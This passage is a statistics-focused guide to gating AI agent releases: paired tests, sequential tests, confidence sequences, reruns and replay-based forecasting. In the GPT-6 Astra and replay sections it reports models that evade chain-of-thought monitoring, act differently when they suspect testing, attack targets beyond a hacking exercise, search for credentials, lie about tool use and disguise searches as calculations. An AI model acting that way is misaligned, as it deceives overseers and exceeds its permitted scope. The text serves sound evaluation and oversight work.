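If each version runs once on each task, only the tasks where their results differ provide evidence about which version is better. Let $b$ be the number of tasks where the current version succeeds and the candidate fails, and $c$ the number where the reverse happens. If the versions are equally good, each difference is equally likely to favour either one, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947.

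Suppose both versions attempt the same 1,000 tasks. Only the current version succeeds on 60 of them ($b = 60$) and only the candidate succeeds on 35 ($c = 35$), so success falls from 90% to 87.5%. An analysis that ignores the pairing puts the fall between −0.3 and 5.3 points, while a paired analysis puts it between 0.6 and 4.4. The paired interval excludes zero, so the team can conclude that the candidate is worse, but not whether the fall is within the 3-point margin.

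In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied this test to compressed models, which are cheaper to run but may be less accurate. Their benchmarks contained up to 25,282 questions. They calculate that in a typical case, where accuracy is 50% and the two models disagree on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing would overstate the variance fivefold. The paired test detected an accuracy drop of only 0.3 points in one 70-billion-parameter model. When they reran an unchanged model, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong, so a gate that treated every newly failed question as a regression would have blocked an identical model.

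Pairing usually helps less for agents that use sampling, because their results also vary between runs of the same task. If the two versions have the same failure rate on each task, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation within tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which would reduce the 680 runs per version to about 480 at the lowest correlation and 160 at the highest.

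If each version runs each of $N$ tasks $m$ times, the team should first calculate the difference in failure rate on each task, $d_i$, and then average:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i \qquad \text{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Treating the task as the unit of analysis avoids counting repeated runs of the same task as independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered comparisons, and the software library *evalci* (2026) handles clustering by resampling whole groups of related results.

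Repeated runs can be more useful for comparing two versions than for estimating one version's failure rate. If both versions run the same tasks and the update changes the failure rate by the same amount on each, the differences between tasks cancel, and running an old task again is about as useful as running a new one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing results by task can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller than without pairing. But if the update breaks only requests to merge accounts, the team still needs to test a variety of those requests, however many times it repeats each one.

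When an update is a small change to one model, testers can shorten the test by dropping tasks whose result never changes between runs. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Removing these nearly halved the test and kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the original model and two compressed versions. Dropping such tasks is risky when testing for harmful actions, because an update could introduce deletions on requests that the current version has always handled safely.

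### Many metrics and false alarms

A team might compare two versions on 20 metrics, including wrong refunds, complaints and cost. If it tests each one at the 5% level and the metrics are independent, an update that changes nothing has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a metric can block the update only if its result is significant at the 0.25% level. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5% but makes real regressions harder to detect.

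The right correction for multiple tests depends on how the gate combines their results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains the rules used at the music company Spotify. Some metrics are guardrails, and each must pass a non-inferiority test before a change can ship. These tests don't need a stricter significance level. A version that is unacceptably worse on deletions can ship only if it passes the deletion test by luck, and the chance of that stays at 2.5% however many other tests there are.

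Guardrails make it harder for good updates to pass. If an unchanged agent has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. To guarantee at least an 80% chance overall, the team needs a 98% chance (power) on each guardrail, which takes about twice as many runs. Schultzberg and colleagues also test every metric for a significant deterioration. Any one of these results can block a release, so the chance of a false alarm rises with the number of metrics.

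Combining all the metrics into one score avoids running many separate tests, but it can hide a serious change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary test of seven types of behaviour, the overall score did not move, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight shifted clearly. Because picking the two largest changes out of seven can produce false alarms, Kaplan wrote new questions for those two behaviours and reported only the results on the new questions. When one metric in a large set looks bad, a release team can likewise retest it on new questions and rely only on those results.

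Kübler and colleagues offer two statistical methods for combining results across benchmarks. The first pools all the disagreements and works best when an update makes everything slightly worse. The second takes the benchmark with the most significant fall and simulates how large that fall would be by chance, which works best when the damage is in one place. The second method suits the support agent better because its wrongful deletions may come from a single kind of request.

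### AgentAssay and tests on patterns of behaviour

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) proposes a tool that builds much of this into the automated checks software teams run before each release. To check that an agent succeeds at least 85% of the time, the tool calculates a 95% interval for the success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above 85%, fails if the whole interval is below 85%, and otherwise gets "inconclusive". An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs would get "inconclusive" after 50 or 100 runs and pass after 200. By default, a person reviews inconclusive results.

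The rule for comparing versions is weaker. A candidate passes if the test finds no significant worsening and had enough power to detect a worsening of a chosen size. If that size is a drop in success rate from 90% to 80%, Bhardwaj's formula requires 215 runs per version for 90% power. Suppose the current version succeeds in 194 runs and the candidate in 183. The candidate passes because the 5-point drop just misses significance. But the 95% interval extends to a drop of 11 points, so the candidate would fail a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin.

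The rule for failing a candidate has a related flaw, because it requires the observed fall to be at least the chosen size. When the true fall is exactly 10 points, the observed fall will be below 10 about half the time by chance, so the candidate would fail only about half the time, instead of the 90% guaranteed by Bhardwaj's theorem. Most of the remaining cases would be inconclusive, so human reviewers would at least see them.

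AgentAssay's more unusual feature is a test on how the agent works. It converts each run into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers that describe, for example, which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. It then applies Hotelling's test, which extends the ordinary comparison of two averages to several measurements at once:

$$T^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\bar f_1-\bar f_2)^{\top} S^{-1} (\bar f_1-\bar f_2)$$

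The vectors $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_2$ are the two versions' average fingerprints, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs, and $S$ measures how the numbers in a fingerprint vary together between runs. A large $T^2$ means the averages differ by more than ordinary variation would explain.

Bhardwaj tested the tool in 7,605 runs with five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, at a total cost of $227. Fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, though the paper's discussion of the same experiment gives the figure as 79%. Pass/fail testing had 0% power, which was the correct result because every agent's pass rate stayed at 100%. The experiment therefore did not measure how often fingerprints would catch a harmful update, and experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still "in preparation".

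A detection rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Kaplan's method checks for false alarms with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference. Running fingerprints through the same test would show how many detections were ordinary variation.

The claimed cost saving of 100% does not apply to a release gate, because it comes from analysing recorded runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new version has no recorded runs until someone pays for them.

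A changed pattern may be an improvement. If the candidate starts checking a customer's identity before every refund, it will be safer, but the extra tool calls and steps will change its fingerprint. A rise in wrongful deletions from 1 in 100,000 runs to 1 in 1,000, however, would barely alter the average fingerprint. The test is therefore better suited to choosing which runs people should read than to blocking releases. If the readers find that the candidate has begun to skip identity checks, the team can count the skipped checks and set a margin for them.

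Comparing outcomes alone can still miss differences between versions. One of Kaplan's models reasons before it answers. When up to three quarters of its training data was harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If an agent's reasoning can be shortened or disabled, the gate should compare the versions under each reasoning setting operators might use.

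### A worked comparison: GPT-6 Astra

The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a much larger comparison. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged misaligned behaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

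Astra's rate is 47% of Sol's. For counts this small compared with the number of tasks, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

$$\frac{34}{73}\times\exp\!\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{34}+\frac{1}{73}}\right) = 0.31 \text{ to } 0.70$$

The data are compatible with a reduction in flags of 30% to 69%. In absolute terms, Astra received 7.2 fewer flags per 10,000 tasks (interval 3.5 to 10.9).

This calculation ignores the pairing, because the card does not give the number of tasks on which both models received a flag. If there were no such tasks, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.0002, and any overlap would make it smaller. Related tasks, such as several from one project, would weaken the evidence, but the variance would have to be about 3.5 times larger before the interval included no difference. On this metric, Astra would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin.

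In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI cites "roughly half as many flags" to support its broader claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. OpenAI also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitor reads. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. Such a large fall in detection seems unlikely for blatant acts, which OpenAI says a monitor can usually recognise from the actions alone, but it is more plausible for subtle deception.

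Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. But this excludes only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that replays of this kind can't establish whether a model has learned to behave well or has learned to misbehave only when it expects to get away with it. Greenblatt still guesses that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, attributes the improvement to general training techniques and points to gains on other tests, but accepts that test awareness is a real difficulty.

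The total also doesn't show that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

Ordinary coding tasks are also weak evidence about harder situations. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. When the instructions did not state whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was simulated influenced these results. OpenAI cautions that its replay is a better guide to internal use than to use by customers, whose tasks differ.

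Even on the tasks OpenAI replayed, the test could miss rarer harms. Neither model received a severity-4 flag, which marks an action as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, 54,218 tasks without such a flag are still compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 18,000, or 11 a day for an agent with as much traffic as the support agent.

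## Stopping tests early and repeating them without misleading the gate

The sample sizes given so far are for tests whose results the team reads once, at the end. In practice, people watch results as they arrive and are tempted to rerun the test when a candidate fails.

Suppose a gate would hold a certain bad update 80% of the time. If the team reruns the whole test after each failure, the chance that the update passes at least once in three tries is

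$$1-0.8^3 = 0.488$$

or about 49%. Nobody has to act in bad faith, since an engineer may sincerely believe that the first failure was a fluke. But even an unchanged agent's score varies from pass to pass, as Bjarnason and colleagues found, so a better result on the second try may be luck. The second test does contain information, but the team should add it to the first instead of replacing it, and judge the total by a rule that allows for two looks.

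Extending a test causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the support team will pass a candidate after 300,000 runs without an unauthorised deletion. If there is one deletion, the team extends the test to 474,000 runs and passes the candidate if there are no more. If there is a second, it extends the test to 630,000 runs on the same condition. Each of these tests alone would pass a version exactly at the owner's limit 5% of the time, but the extensions give that version three chances to pass, which raises the total to about 9%. Splitting the 5% equally among the three tests would keep the total below 5%, but the first test would then need 409,000 runs without a deletion.

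Repeatedly checking a test designed for a single use also causes false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix did this in the hope of catching faults early. The researchers simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and checked for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests set at the 5% level raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. A test designed for continuous checking raised none.

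### Believing the score of the best candidate

A team that tests many versions and picks the best is also likely to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Suppose it writes 20 sets of instructions for the support agent, all with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each in 500 runs. The best will score about 92.5% on average, but its success rate in use will still be 90%.

The effect on rare failures can be worse. If each of the 20 versions attempts an unauthorised deletion in 1 of every 100 runs, a given version has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without an attempt, but the chance that at least one version does so is 63%. The team could then present a version with a clean record and a 95% upper bound of 1% on its rate of attempts, although that bound is valid only for a version chosen before the test. Retesting the chosen version in 300 new runs solves the problem with far fewer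 extra runs than making the original test strict enough for all 20, which would take about 600 runs of each.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect on mathematics and law questions, using automatic searches for better prompts with eleven models. The best prompt's score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. Part of that gap is a real advantage of the best prompt, because the reference comes from a rule that chooses among the prompts almost at random. Under that rule, a prompt that scores 10 points higher is only about 11% more likely to be chosen. A fairer comparison in the same paper picks the winner on half the questions and scores it on the other half, averaging over ten splits. In that comparison, the best score was 0.7 to 0.9 points too high on average, which is small but can reverse a decision. In one case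 with GLM-4, the best prompt appeared to beat the default by 0.2 points but scored 0.7 points below it on the held-out questions.

When every version is expensive to test, a team can choose among candidates while testing them. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of candidates with the current version on tasks in a shared random order. The method divides one error allowance among all the candidates and keeps the current version if the budget runs out before a decision. In six recorded experiments where a model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, the method decided every round after an average of 19.4% of the possible runs and made no wrong decisions. Its guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks, so a winner might still do worse on new ones.

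### Wald's sequential test

A sequential test lets the team check the results after every run while still controlling the error rates. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, which grew out of industrial quality control.

Suppose the support agent's owner regards a wrong refund in 1% of runs as acceptable and in 3% as unacceptable. The owner will tolerate a 5% chance of blocking an agent at the first rate ($\alpha$) and a 5% chance of passing one at the second ($\beta$). After each run, the test compares how probable the results would be at the two rates. A clean run has a probability of 0.97 at the unacceptable rate and 0.99 at the acceptable one, and a failure has a probability of 0.03 or 0.01. The test adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

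$$\text{clean run: } \ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} = -0.0204 \qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} = +1.0986$$

The thresholds depend only on the two error rates:

$$\text{pass at } \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} = -2.944 \qquad \text{block at } \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = +2.944$$

With no failures, the total reaches −2.944 after 145 runs and the candidate passes. One failure offsets about 54 clean runs. Two failures add only 2.197, which is too little to block the candidate. Three can block it if they all occur within the first 20 runs.

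| Failures so far | Pass on reaching run | Block if the latest failure came by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | – |
| 1 | 200 | – |
| 2 | 254 | – |
| 3 | 309 | 20 |
| 4 | 364 | 75 |

A pass is evidence against a failure rate of 3%, but it doesn't prove that the rate is below 1%. A fixed test that allows no failures could rule out 3% in just 99 runs, but it would block an agent with the acceptable failure rate of 1% in 63% of tests. The sequential test takes longer because an agent can still pass after an early failure.

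A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 520 to keep both error rates at 5%. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test averages about 290 runs if the true rate is 1% and 200 if it is 3%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer runs on average at either of those true rates.

If the true rate lies between the two, neither 5% guarantee applies. The test would pass an agent with a rate of 1.5% about 73% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% about 38% of the time. The test also takes longest in this range, averaging about 390 runs at a rate of 1.8%, and some tests would run much longer. The team should set a maximum number of runs and decide beforehand what happens if the test reaches it. If an undecided test holds the release, the maximum can't increase the chance of passing a bad version.

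Bhardwaj applies the same method to agents, with an acceptable success rate of 90% and an unacceptable one of 80%. According to the paper, the fixed test takes 109 runs, while the sequential test takes an average of 52 for a good agent and 34 for a bad one. The figure of 34 seems to be a mistake, since the paper's formula gives about 54 runs in both cases, but the sequential test still takes about half as many runs as the fixed one.

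For rare deletions, the sequential test saves fewer runs than one might hope. If the acceptable rate is one in a million and the unacceptable rate is one in 100,000, a candidate with no deletions needs 327,000 runs to pass, slightly more than the rule of three requires. For an agent at the acceptable rate, the test takes about 400,000 runs on average, compared with 630,000 for the fixed test that allows two deletions. A version that deletes a record in 1 of every 1,000 runs would usually fail after about 2,000 runs, but the fixed test could stop almost as early because a third deletion guarantees failure.

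The calculation assumes independent runs with a constant failure rate. If the test begins with easy tasks, a candidate may pass before it reaches a hard one, so the team should put the tasks in random order. Repeating a few tasks many times would also make the thresholds too lenient.

### Bounds that stay valid at every look

Wald's test gives a verdict on two chosen rates. A team may also want an estimate of the failure rate, or of the difference between two versions, that it can read at any time. A confidence sequence provides one. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. If $C_n$ is the interval after $n$ runs and $p$ is the true rate, the two guarantees are

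$$\text{ordinary interval: } P(p \in C_n) \ge 0.95 \text{ for one planned } n$$

$$\text{confidence sequence: } P(p \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 0.95$$

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to use imaginary bets. A tester starts with £1 and bets at fair odds against the claim that the failure rate is 1%. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. Reaching £20 at any point is therefore good evidence that the claim is false. The tester bets separately against each possible rate, and the confidence sequence contains every rate against which the bets have not yet reached £20.

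Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, use this idea to compare error counts from software versions. Suppose the support team runs both versions side by side in equal numbers and counts blocked deletion attempts. If the versions are equally likely to make them, each new attempt is equally likely to come from either. With $a$ attempts by the candidate and $b$ by the current version, the simplest form of their test calculates

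$$O = \frac{2^{a+b}\,a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}$$

and reports a difference as soon as $O$ reaches 20. That happens at 8 attempts to 0 or 16 to 3. A test planned for a single look would need only 6 to 0 or 12 to 3, so the freedom to look after every attempt costs a few extra failures. The method remains valid if attempts become more common at certain times of day, provided the change affects both versions equally.

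*Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals because they spread their error allowance over infinitely many sample sizes, while an ordinary interval uses it all on one. Howard and colleagues report that their intervals can stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones across a large range of sample sizes. The difference can be larger when failures are few. In an example from *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls agents, the upper bound on one error rate rose from 6.6% to 19.2%. Halving an interval's width takes roughly four times as many runs.

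Stopping early can make up for the greater width of a confidence sequence. In a simulation in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), the sequence was about twice as wide as the ordinary interval but allowed the experiment to stop after 70 periods on average instead of 190. Its power was 79%, compared with 90% for the ordinary interval. A confidence sequence is therefore a good choice for catching large regressions quickly, but an ordinary interval is better for a team that will look at the results only once.

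The team also needs a rule for stopping when nothing is wrong, because a test that stops only on finding a difference may never end if the versions are equal. Lindon and colleagues stop the test and reject the update when the interval excludes zero, or accept it when the interval shows that any difference is smaller than a preset tolerance. For agents that repeat a fixed set of tasks, *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) allows the team to check the results after each complete pass, so every check covers the same mix of tasks.

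Stopping a test early distorts the observed failure rate even when the verdict is sound. A candidate blocked after three failures in 20 runs has an observed failure rate of 15%, but its true rate may well be much lower. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) also notes that stopping points vary between repetitions, which can make results harder to reproduce.

Some statisticians think these corrections are unnecessary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian view, in which conclusions depend on the prior and the data but not on why the test ended. If a team's prior matches the candidates it receives, and it ships only when the probability of an acceptable failure rate reaches 95%, then on average at most 5% of the versions it ships will be unacceptable. But an over-optimistic prior removes that limit, and the rule doesn't limit the chance of passing a particular bad version. An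 owner who needs that chance limited for every unacceptable version still has to account for repeated looks at the results.

### Losses that add up over many releases

Small losses that each stay within the allowed margin add up over many releases, and they compound if the margin is a percentage of the current rate. Suppose the team tolerates a 10% relative rise in blocked deletion attempts at each weekly release, and every candidate causes the full 10% rise. Attempts would be 3.1 times as common as at the start after 12 weeks, and about 140 times as common after a year.

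Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A new version could be up to 5 points worse on sensitivity or specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly) if it was better on the other. The simulated developer submitted versions that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Both measures fell from about 79% to 72% when each version was compared only with the last approved one, but stayed at about 78% when each was compared with the original.

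A fixed reference prevents the slow decline but can let later versions lose improvements. In a second simulation, the original scored 70% on both measures, and later versions improved before alternately declining and recovering. Comparing each version only with the original left the software at 75%, because almost any version beat the original. Requiring each version to match every approved predecessor left it at 80%. The simulations use invented developers, so they demonstrate the mechanism without showing how common it is.

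If the support team uses a fixed reference alongside the current version, a practical compromise is to replace the reference only with a version that proves significantly better. Feng and colleagues study a similar rule. The reference and the current version should both run in the same test as the candidate. If a supplier has withdrawn the model behind the reference, the team can use a fixed minimum success rate and a fixed limit on harmful actions instead.

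The chance of a wrong pass also accumulates across releases. If ten of a year's candidates are unacceptable and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. The team could instead divide a single 5% allowance equally among 50 releases, or 0.1% each. A test that allows no deletions would then need 691,000 runs per release instead of 300,000, just over twice as many for a standard fifty times stricter. If the allowance had to last indefinitely, it would eventually leave almost nothing for new releases. Feng and colleagues therefore limit expected errors within a moving window of releases, and suggest thorough expert reviews every few years with automatic checks in between.

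### When a rerun is legitimate

Some tests fail because a server crashes or a login expires. The team may need to rerun them, but this can easily hide real failures by the agent. If the team reruns only the tests that failed and keeps the second result, an agent that fails in 1 in 1,000 runs will appear to fail in 1 in 1,000,000, assuming the failures are independent.

The team should define infrastructure faults before the test, using evidence that doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeded, such as server logs. Whoever applies the definition should not know which version was running. The team then repeats every affected run, including those that passed, and keeps the original results on record. A crash that the agent caused, for example by filling the server's memory, counts as a failure, as does a time-out that customers would also experience. If the candidate has many more faults than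 the current version, the team should investigate before rerunning anything.

A fault can be hard to distinguish from a real failure. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested a coding agent on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allocations. Allocating up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious crashes, but allocating more than that helped the agent solve tasks it would otherwise have failed. Rerunning a test on a bigger server may therefore make the task easier.

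Sometimes a rerun is impossible. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI evaluated two models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model's score could differ by up to 4.6 points depending on whether it would have solved all or none of the 23 missing tasks. A gate can handle such gaps by counting every missing run as a failure for the candidate and a success for the current version. If the candidate still passes, the gaps don't affect the decision; otherwise, the team needs to complete the missing runs.

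### Why test tasks wear out

After a failed gate, developers study the failed tasks and change the agent until it passes them. This may fix the underlying fault, or it may only teach the agent to handle those particular requests. Testing every edit on the same tasks also means the team will tend to keep edits that scored well by luck. As a result, the score rises faster than performance on new requests.

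Models can also memorise published tasks, which is partly why OpenAI urged developers to move from SWE-bench Verified to the newer SWE-Bench Pro. A private test set avoids much of this problem, but it still gradually becomes less reliable if developers see its results for each task.

The support team can therefore keep two sets of tasks. Developers use one freely, while the gate uses the other and reports only the verdict and overall rates. Even these results reveal something about the tasks each time, so the team should regularly replace some gate tasks with new ones from recent traffic. Much higher scores on the old tasks than on the new ones suggest that the agent has been fitted to the old ones, although customers' requests may also have become harder. If the agent wrongly deletes a record during a gate test, developers need to see that task to fix the fault. The team should then move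 the task to a permanent set of checks for known faults and replace it with a new one in the estimate of the failure rate.

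## Replaying past traffic to predict failure rates after release

Drawing new gate tasks from recent traffic keeps a test close to real use, but people still have to turn each request into a task. Replay avoids that step: the team cuts off past conversations with the current version just before a reply and has the candidate write the reply. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with what happened in real use and found mixed results.

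### From past conversations to a forecast

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations and cut each conversation off after that message. The candidate version writes the next reply. An automated auditor then searches the new replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They finalise the grading instructions for each item and count how many replies the grader flags. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with that version.

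Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of some failure when candidate $X$ continues conversations that users had with current version $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the rate in real use after $X$ replaces $Y$. The forecast is

$$\hat r(X) = r(X \to Y)$$

The sample is random, so it already has the right mix of requests, and nobody has to estimate each type's share of traffic. However, the rate is per reply, and a run may contain several replies.

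Replay also covers only one reply at a time. Suppose a customer asks the support agent for a refund and then asks it to close a duplicate account. A replay of the second request starts after the current version has handled the refund. If the candidate would have opened the wrong customer's record during the refund and deleted it later, no single replay would include both steps. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns, and their forecasts did not improve meaningfully. But they used ChatGPT conversations, where harm may depend less on earlier steps.

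The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. They tracked 20 categories of failure, of which 11 were kinds of unacceptable content, such as harassment, and 9 were kinds of behaviour, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

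The researchers had traffic from four releases but could forecast only three, because the data included no predecessor to GPT-5. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on April 20 and looked at the outcomes the next day. They therefore finished the main forecasts after the release but before they saw the outcomes.

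### How the forecasts compared with real use

The simplest prediction is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the categories that both methods covered, replay correctly predicted the direction of 92% of changes of at least 1.5-fold, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

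The first comparison covers only 13 changes. Replay predicted 12 correctly and the difficult prompts 7. Three of the five disagreements concerned extremist content, where the difficult prompts produced no failures with either version, and the researchers counted a tie as wrong. Replay also had little evidence there. For GPT-5.4, it forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, or about one flagged reply against two in a sample of 200,000. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would be right in all five disagreements about 6% of the time. When the researchers included smaller changes, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

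A gate with a fixed limit also needs an estimate of the failure rate itself. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
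| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a team relying on the old rate would not have expected. But its forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. The forecast implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's actual rate, whereas the behaviour became three times as common.

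Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers had predicted that replay would beat the simplest possible forecast, which is that each rate stays the same. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If $p$ is the forecast rate and $q$ the observed one, the score is

$$L = -\left[\,q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

and lower is better. Replay had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the data gave no support to the prediction (p = 0.66). A few common failures dominate this average. Replay lost heavily on fabricated facts and gained almost as much on lying about tools. The result had looked more favourable (p = 0.20) until the researchers found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

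Replay did better than the difficult prompts, with the lower score in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected an error in this comparison too after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as a confirmed prediction. They had also converted scores on the difficult prompts into rates by fitting a line for each category to only three earlier releases, which is a weak basis for a forecast.

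Williams and colleagues emphasise the categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, where replay beat the no-change forecast in 8 of 11. It did so in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a release decision, but this selection uses the outcome. The no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every selected category, and a team deciding whether to ship can't know in advance which categories those will be.

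OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for replay and a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are less impressive than they sound. Some failures are over a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast will put them in roughly the right order. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

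The direction of the errors is more worrying for a gate. Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of at least 1.5, and all nine were too low. If forecasts for the support agent also tended to be too low, a forecast just under the owner's limit would be a poor reason to ship.

### Finding failures that nobody was tracking

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. When they later ran their auditor on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour. The result is useful because the old conversations contained no examples of calculator hacking and no existing test covered it. However, the result is retrospective and concerns only one fairly common behaviour.

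For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers assumed that the auditor would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown behaviours with a total error of 5%. Under these assumptions, the audit rules out only new behaviours that would appear an average of about 20 times or more, which is at least once in every 35,000 replies. The rule of three requires an average of only three cases, but it applies to a failure that the grader already knows how to recognise.

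### Separating errors of simulation from changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people use the new version differently. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. With $X$ as GPT-5.4 and $Y$ as GPT-5.2,

$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)} = \frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)} \times \frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}$$

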